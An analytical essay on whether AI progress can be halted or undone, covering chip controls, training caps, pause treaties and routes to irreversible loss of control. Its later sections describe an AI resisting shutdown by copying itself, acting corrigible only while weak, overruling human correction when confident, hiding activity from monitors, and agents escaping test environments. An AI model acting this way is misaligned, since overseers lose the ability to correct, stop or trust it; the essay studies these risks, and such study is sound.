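He calls a model dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe or substantially help people build a model that would. The ratings are his judgement. Broadly, he thinks people can reverse political decisions but not the spread of information.

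### Whether people can forget how

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people could lose even the ability to make nuclear weapons. They interviewed weapon designers, who depend heavily on tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up from colleagues and can't fully write down. If countries stopped designing bombs and the last designers retired without successors, a later government would have the textbooks but would have to rediscover much of the rest. The world would then have uninvented nuclear weapons in an "important (though qualified) sense".

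Part of their evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the work. In a summary for The Independent, they recount that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Later programmes were not much quicker, even with help. British scientists, some of whom had worked at Los Alamos, took more than five years from their government's decision in January 1947 to their first test in October 1952. Much of that time went on producing plutonium, so missing skill explains only part of it.

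An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence on the other side. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they didn't have to build the weapon. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, that also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, a test site and institutions able to manage a huge construction project.

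South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Workers dismantled the bombs and destroyed the design documents, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, and international inspectors checked that it had ended. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes lasting disarmament as "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and ideas. By that standard, South Africa only partly unmade its programme. It kept its enriched uranium and its engineers remembered their work, so it could have built bombs again, though it hasn't. De Klerk also was not in a nuclear arms race, since the war in Angola was winding down and no rival was building a bomb to use against South Africa.

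AI would be much harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. Researchers have published many of its main methods along with the code, and anyone can run code without knowing why it works. They can also try out an idea on a small model in an afternoon, whereas nobody can test a nuclear bomb discreetly. Some of the skills used at frontier companies aren't written down, and few people have them. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit enough of those people for a secret project without being noticed. Much of this skill might fade if a halt lasted for decades, but AI systems now have some of it too, and saved copies of those systems would preserve it.

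### Copies of trained models

Nobody can recall a model once its weights (its trained parameters) are public, so after any ban people could still use AI as capable as the best open-weight models already released.

The earlier estimate that open models are about three months behind comes from Raschka, who counts the days since a public closed model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for an earlier model.

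How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on.

Governments have roughly as long to impose a ban as open models take to match closed ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous hacking ability on 1 January, an open model with the same ability might appear in July or August. Until then, governments could still prevent this by forbidding the open model's release everywhere, but after a single upload, the release would be permanent. Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer" and argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that societies should use it to prepare for the ability instead of trying to stop its spread. This is sensible advice for hacking, because people can repair their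 software, but it helps much less if the ability is building superhuman AI, because people may have no defence to prepare.

Stopping the leaders would slow everyone else too, so open models that are three months behind could take longer than three months to catch up with a halted frontier. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to borrow and needs twelve months to catch up.

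A ban on using a model would be far harder to enforce than a ban on training one. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a government that did delete a model couldn't prove it to a rival, because training leaves copies on many machines and nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

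Barnett would therefore stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, and would let people keep using existing models, which he considers safe enough. That judgement is questionable because his definition of a dangerous model includes models that could substantially help to build one, and today's models already do a growing share of AI research. If today's models meet that definition, governments have already missed the easiest time to stop, though they could still withhold the large computing clusters that a successor would need.

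### Chips and a cap on training

A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers, so governments can control the supply of chips in a way they can't control published methods or copied models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took enormous resources, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but they are a bottleneck mainly for training models. Barnett fears that once large numbers of chips have spread to places nobody tracks, governments may never find them all. However, chips become outdated within a few years, so controlling new production would gradually restore some control over the chips in use.

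The American licensing rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, well below the 10,000 chips Barnett gives as the low end for training a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid it by splitting a cluster in two. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The government also extended licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception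 for American-owned buyers. But it formally dropped an earlier control on exporting model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule doesn't limit how much computing power an American company may use, so it's a way to stay ahead rather than to halt AI development. A halt would need many of the same enforcement tools, including records of who rents large computing clusters. But if the controls push China into making its own advanced chips, they will also end the concentration of chip production that makes those tools useful.

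A cap on the size of training runs would slow progress without stopping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. More efficient methods have also reduced the computing power needed for a given performance. If they cut it to a third each year, the two trends together have the same effect as a fifteenfold annual increase in computing power. A cap would leave only the threefold gain from better methods, so an advance that now takes a year would take about two and a half years.

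The cap also gets weaker with time. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 100 times as much computing power as the cap allows, and the amount needed falls by a factor *r* each year. The ability comes within reach after

ln 100 / ln *r* years,

which is 4.2 years when *r* is 3. No single measured value of *r* has general support. The *International AI Safety Report* gives 2 to 6, from a 2024 study, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83, which means that the requirement halves every eight months.

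| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time until the ability comes within the cap |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 2.83-fold | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

One reason for the disagreement is that researchers have few comparable models to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimated how much models improved on a fixed training budget, and its results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year.

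Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up, but they would eventually have to police machines too small to find. If the number of chips needed for a given training run fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would fit on a single chip in a little over eight years.

But a cap might slow the search for efficient methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older design to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs, so methods may have seemed to improve quickly partly because the runs were growing. If a cap slowed the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance to 1.5-fold, the cap would last about eleven years. This estimate is encouraging for supporters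 of a cap, but it rests partly on extrapolation, and AI systems that do research could speed up progress again.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that controlling chips isn't enough, because progress would continue through better data and algorithms. A lasting halt would also have to restrict some research. Barnett suggests that inspectors keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That might be feasible while only a few people can advance the field, but it would fail if AI systems could do the research instead.

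### Contracts, customers and jobs

AI companies have also promised to spend a great deal of money. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic needs to grow fast to pay for these commitments, and its suppliers and their lenders need it to succeed, so all of them would have reason to oppose a halt.

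Such commitments make a halt expensive but not impossible. The parties can renegotiate a contract, and a government can compensate the losers or let some companies fail. A halt also wouldn't leave all the chips idle. In Gan's scenario, a leading company uses half of its computing power to develop better models, and during a halt it could sell that half to customers if it found enough of them. The loss would fall mostly on investors who had paid for growth that depended on better models.

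Jobs and habits are a stronger obstacle to banning AI than to halting its progress. A company that has reorganised its work around AI would be hurt badly by losing its current model, but much less by never getting the next one. This is another reason to let people keep existing models. The obstacle still grows over time because of the lock-in described earlier. Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and notes that the people who run them tend to be the strongest believers in the benefits of building advanced AI.

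### Three plans for a halt

The published plans differ greatly in how long they would stop the work.

| Plan | What stops | For how long | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Frontier development in the United States, and in countries that join | One month at first | Negotiations on what to do next |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Software progress from about 2030, then all frontier progress from 2035 | Until 2040 | Growth in computing power, safety research |
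| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above a threshold, and research that would undermine it | Until developers can build superintelligence safely | Use of existing models |

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, makes the least demanding proposal. A panel of experts would decide when AI had reached an agreed threshold. The United States would then pause for a month and call a convention of countries to settle how to govern what came next. Public Chinese models are about three months behind American ones, so the United States could probably pause for a month without losing its lead. The month wouldn't accomplish much unless the negotiators agreed to a longer pause.

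In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit the data centres where AI is trained. To deter cheating, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they receive regular coded messages from the other country.

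*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways a race could end: somebody stops it by agreement or force, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's capacity to continue, or several reach superintelligence together. The AI Futures Project's plan uses the threat of mutual destruction to maintain an agreement.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would move all large clusters into monitored data centres and track every new chip. Its restrictions are the most demanding of the three plans, but it leaves fewer dangerous methods available to anyone who cheats. None of the plans aims to prevent superhuman AI permanently. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. A halt that governments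 could keep renewing would still refute the claim that superhuman AI will arrive whatever people choose.

### Whether a pause stores up a worse race

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that if software is paused while computing power keeps growing, any later race would be much faster. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Forbidden methods would also accumulate, because companies would have to publish new algorithms even if nobody was allowed to use them.

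The deal then depends on each side being willing to destroy the other's data centres, which Forethought doubts. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks would also discourage them from punishing a violation of the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China bombed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return, and it would have to destroy factories and robots as well to prevent a quick recovery. The exchange would also weaken China's relative position, because each country would be left with only the chips it keeps in storage, giving China a tenth of America's computing power instead of about half. Forethought suggests programming AI systems to bomb the data centres automatically, but this would give AI the power to start an attack under a deal meant to keep people in control of AI.

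Whether a fragile deal is still worth having depends on how dangerous the world would be without one. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe with no deal, *s* the chance if the deal holds and *b* the chance if it collapses. The deal reduces the danger overall if its probability of holding is above (*b* − *d*)/(*b* − *s*). With some made-up values:

| No deal (*d*) | Deal holds (*s*) | Deal collapses (*b*) | Probability of holding must be above |
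|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 60% | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 10% | 99% | 10% |

Forethought grants that someone who expects disaster anyway should accept even a shaky deal. But someone who thinks a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion has more to lose, because the plan would remove that shortage.

Another reply is to stop making chips instead. Forethought leans towards halting the growth of computing power first and letting software improve slowly. Its best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. If the halt turned out to be a mistake, governments could build more chips later, whereas a government that had spent ten years building data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and AI that improves through computing power may be easier to supervise, because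 a larger model can reason in words that people can read, while a smaller one might have to use an internal code.

Gan's model estimates how long two countries would keep cooperating on a pause in AI development. Each monitors the other for secret advances and needs time to respond to them. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats can overtake the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the response time has fallen from 12 months to 6.9, and beyond that point the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Cooperation lasts 25.5 months if both countries verifiably do matching safety research, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's full pause is supposed to last 60 months.

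That comparison is probably too harsh on the plan. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The plan's own figures, as Forethought quotes them, imply growth of roughly 1.6-fold a year during the full pause, so doubling would take about three times as long. If the response time also shrank about a third as fast, cooperation could last nearly five years even without the other improvements. Because Gan's numbers are hypothetical, the useful result is the general one that a pause lasts longer if fewer new chips arrive during it.

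Political agreement may be harder to achieve than inspections. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that cooperation with China is possible but objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. Friedman also argues that data centres built to be vulnerable would tempt each side to strike first in a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's open research but finds almost no detail about how the United States and China would make decisions together.

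The agreement would also have to stay in force after the leaders who signed it left office. A deal made in 2029 would face American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 before the planned restart. If each election had a 10% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the deal would have an 81% chance of surviving both. That is enough for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe without a deal at 50%, as in the second row of the table, but not for someone who puts it at 10%.

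## Whether anything could be undone after superhuman AI exists

If governments never agree on a halt, or agree to one and fail to keep it, somebody may build superhuman AI. People might still be able to correct it, limit it or switch it off, and the outcome is irreversible only if they can't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone doesn't meet that test. A company's directors, for example, leave most decisions to its managers but can still dismiss them.

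The loss could become permanent in four main ways. AI could improve too fast for anyone to step in, or it could resist being switched off. Its first owner could use it to stay in power for good. Or people could gradually hand over so many functions to AI that they could never take them back.

### Improvement too fast for anyone to step in

People usually make a dangerous technology safer by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. An intelligence explosion could leave no time for that, because people might discover what was wrong with one system only after it had built several successors. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A single system with bad aims could also deliberately corrupt all its successors.

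For this to happen, AI would have to improve itself faster than people could intervene. Good and Vinge expected runaway progress, while Thorstad doubts it. Ord has doubts because of the time each step takes. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and developing better training methods takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the process. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up until it reaches a steady machine pace, then slow down as AI approaches the limits of, for example, silicon chips or the available training data.

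How reassuring this is depends on the machine pace. In a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so that after four years the speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than some minimum time, the speed stays finite but can still rise enormously:

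| Minimum time for a doubling | Time until doublings take the minimum | Increase in speed over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 years | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 3 years | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 3.5 years | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 3.9 years | 4,096-fold |

If the minimum time for a loop is one month, a government that takes six months to agree on a response would face AI 64 times as fast as when it started, compared with twice as fast if the minimum is six months. Nobody knows the minimum, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their loops take.

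Progress may also be uneven. Much of the recent improvement came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord notes that performance may level off where no such check exists. AI could then far exceed people at mathematics and programming but remain worse at judgement and long-term planning, the skills people would need to stay in charge. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks people overestimate this bottleneck, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but that it could also take 10 to 20.

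A very fast intelligence explosion wouldn't by itself make anything permanent, because people might still be able to switch off the system it produced. Speed matters because it leaves them less time to make sure they can.

### A system that resists being switched off

As Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, which they wrote for MIRI, a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. The argument that such a system would also resist shutdown runs like this:

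1. A company builds a system that pursues some goal over a long period.
2. The system can achieve more of nearly any goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.
3. Its goal differs from what people want, so at some point they try to stop it or change it.
4. It is capable enough to prevent them, for example by copying itself to other computers.
5. People never become capable enough to succeed at a later attempt.

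An AI system can have a reason to resist being turned off even if it has no desire for power. If its only goal is to prove theorems, for example, it will prove fewer of them if somebody turns it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), has long argued, correctly, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power with it.

The first step is easier to doubt. A system that only has to finish a translation by noon gains nothing by still running tomorrow, so developers could build only systems with short, limited tasks. But competition pushes them toward systems that run for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that long-running models can solve difficult, open-ended problems, but that their persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

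Good behaviour in a weak system is also poor evidence about a strong one. Suppose a system expects people to switch it off with probability *p*. If it accepts this, it keeps running with probability 1 − *p*. If it resists, it succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise people switch it off for certain. A system that cares only about continuing its work should therefore resist when

*s* > 1 − *p*.

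If *p* is 10%, a system with a 5% chance of resisting successfully will cooperate, but it will resist once that chance is above 90%. While it is weak, it behaves just like a system that really accepts correction.

The best reply to the worry that a superhuman AI would resist being switched off is to build systems that accept it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described one way to do so, in a model called the off-switch game. The system's goal is to do what people want, but it is unsure what that is, so it has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose it is considering an action that would do people either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm, and it puts the chance of harm at 40%. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average. If it lets people decide and they always judge correctly, they stop the action when it would do harm, and the average rises to 0.6.

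But people make mistakes. If they misjudge the action with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth 0.6 − *e*, which is better than acting alone only if *e* is below 40%. In general, the system should defer only if people are wrong less often than it would be. A superhuman system that was wrong 1% of the time would therefore overrule people who were wrong 5% of the time, even if its goals were identical to theirs. Developers who want to keep control need a system that accepts correction even when it is confident, perhaps rightly, that the people correcting it are mistaken.

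Nobody has shown that this is impossible. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, outlines how he thinks the technical part of the problem gets solved. According to Reed, Irving also thinks the AI companies' plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

### Halting the systems of 2026

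OpenAI can stop its current research models quickly. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models' output stops too, so a model could not keep itself running simply by disabling it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists other safeguards, including closed environments during research and close monitoring when staff use a model.

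The 35-second halt begins only when somebody decides to act. In the September incident described earlier, the alarm came within 15 minutes, a delay that could be about 25 times as long as the halt. Monitoring also takes extra compute, about 20% at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), which a company in a close race might be tempted to save.

AI agents nevertheless left their test environments several times in 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident that lasted several days.

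Control Room covers OpenAI's own research computers, so it could not stop a copy running somewhere else. A much stronger system might also hide what it was doing, or persuade the staff that nothing was wrong, so nobody would order a halt. Stopping today's models in 35 seconds is therefore very little evidence that OpenAI could stop a model that resisted, though it is good evidence about models that don't resist.

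The escapes show that developers can fail to contain even systems they are still able to stop. An agent that leaves its test environment to finish a task has broken its limits, but it hasn't necessarily tried to avoid being switched off. People could still act afterwards, as OpenAI did in September when it abandoned the affected training run. The failure to contain these systems is a bad sign for stronger ones, but it doesn't establish that those would be unstoppable.

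OpenAI's experience with the long-running model shows how correction can work. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. This was possible only because people could take the model offline. If a system failed in a new way and could also prevent its withdrawal, developers could not correct it this way.

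OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts part of this problem. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases, like those in other safety-critical industries, as a goal. It says they will probably be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

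### An owner who can't be removed

Even a superhuman AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could also make the outcome permanent for everyone else. The first state or company to build it would use it to develop better weapons or to disable its rivals' projects. Once no rival could catch up, the owner would use AI to put down any opposition at home. Rendall and colleagues write that this could replace international anarchy, in which no state stands above the rest, with a hierarchy. They add that if the owner lost control, the AI itself might end up at the top.

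No government has ever stayed dominant permanently. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and empires have fallen to rivals, rebellions and quarrels over the succession. AI might remove some of these threats. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but a government with AI soldiers and officials would not face that risk. An AI could also keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler died.

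Permanence is a matter of degree. An advantage that eventually ends can still be irreversible for everyone now alive and for many generations after them. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If AI reduced that yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, which is longer than writing has existed.

The strongest objection is that rivals would keep one another in check. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. They also cite others who think spies would soon erase any lead. The leading developers are also only months apart. But if AI doubled in speed every month, a three-month lead would make the leader's AI eight times as fast as its rival's, so rivalry is a good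 safeguard only if AI improves slowly.

It also helps only if each side controls its own AI. If several superhuman systems had all escaped human control, they might check one another without leaving people any say in the result.

### Handing over until nobody can take it back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without AI rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. In the United States, payments for labour equal about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%. Governments everywhere depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the police.

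AI could remove that need step by step. First, companies replace staff with AI because it is cheaper and better, and companies that refuse lose out to their competitors. Less of the economy's income then goes to workers, so what they want has less influence on what companies produce. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens. Finally, AI takes over policing and defence, so people can no longer bring down a government by refusing to cooperate, even if it still holds elections and ignores the results.

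Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to rescue another shifts the burden. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, for instance, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People also might not notice the danger in time. In a simplified model that their paper uses as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task, so workers would be getting richer during the years when they could most easily resist.

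Skills can disappear too. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace workers with AI often deplete the human abilities needed to govern complex systems. If people work for 40 years and a profession stops training newcomers, about half its members will have retired after 20 years, and all of them after 40. This alone would rarely be irreversible, since people could relearn the skills from records or from the AI itself. But it would make taking work back from AI slower and more expensive, which would give people a reason to delay.

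The argument assumes that AI replaces people in nearly everything they do, and that people don't reclaim their influence while they still can. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax such corporations and redistribute the money. The disagreement is about whether those powers would survive if the state no longer needed the people who hold them.

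Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest evidence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of states with little incentive to look after their people, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which are fairly prosperous. But their citizens have little say in how they are governed, so both countries fit the argument about influence better than the argument about poverty. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one. But most of Norway's economy still depends on people's work, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people altogether. It does support the paper's advice to pass protective tax laws before governments lose the incentive to do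 so.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. He expects the mere prospect of advanced AI to cause political conflict, after which the course of events might branch, reverse or jump. This is a strong reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly to the end, but a weaker reason to expect people to win, because they would be less likely to win a conflict that began after AI had taken over the police and the army.

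This danger gives people more time and more chances to turn back than the other three. Kulveit and colleagues call the end result "effectively irreversible", but earlier in the process, a country that had automated half its offices could still hire people again, even if it cost a great deal.

### Answers that may come too late

People can settle an argument about the safety of an ordinary technology by trying it. With superhuman AI, the same test could be fatal if nobody can stop the system. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The estimate is rough and reflects his view that several fundamental debates remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

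The debates are hard to settle. Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly in autumn 2026 about how dangerous AI is. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied to Pinker's reasons for thinking that AI may not be so dangerous, and Pinker was still defending the sceptical side in late November.

Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if waiting can reduce it or if the danger is bad enough to avoid anyway. Suppose superhuman AI is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and a ten-year pause would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Building it now is worth 0 on average. If researchers could learn during the pause which outcome to expect, people would build it only in the good case, and the pause would be worth half of 90, or 45. If they learned nothing, the pause would gain nothing in this example.

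A sceptic could use this against Irving by arguing that if only a superhuman system can reveal how superhuman systems behave, ten more years of research won't answer the question. Irving's reply, as Reed reports it, is to use the time for a much broader range of theoretical and empirical alignment research. He can also point out that his estimate concerns everyone's death. Someone who thinks this outcome would be much worse than success would be good has a reason to hold back even if researchers learn nothing during a pause.

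### Losing control and building the machine

Loss of control is irreversible almost by definition, because if people could later correct or shut down the AI by their own efforts, they would not really have lost control. They might still regain it by luck, if the AI broke down or handed control back. But this doesn't show how likely loss of control is.

Someone could think competition makes superhuman AI nearly certain and still expect people to be able to switch it off. Whether building it would lead to loss of control depends on facts nobody yet knows, such as how fast AI can improve itself and whether developers can correct a system far more capable than they are.

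Switching off the first superhuman AI would not undo everything. Its builders would still know how to make another, and anyone with a copy of the model could start it again. To prevent this, governments would need much the same inspections and limits on computing as they would have needed to prevent the first one, and they would have to enforce them against people who knew for certain that it could be built.
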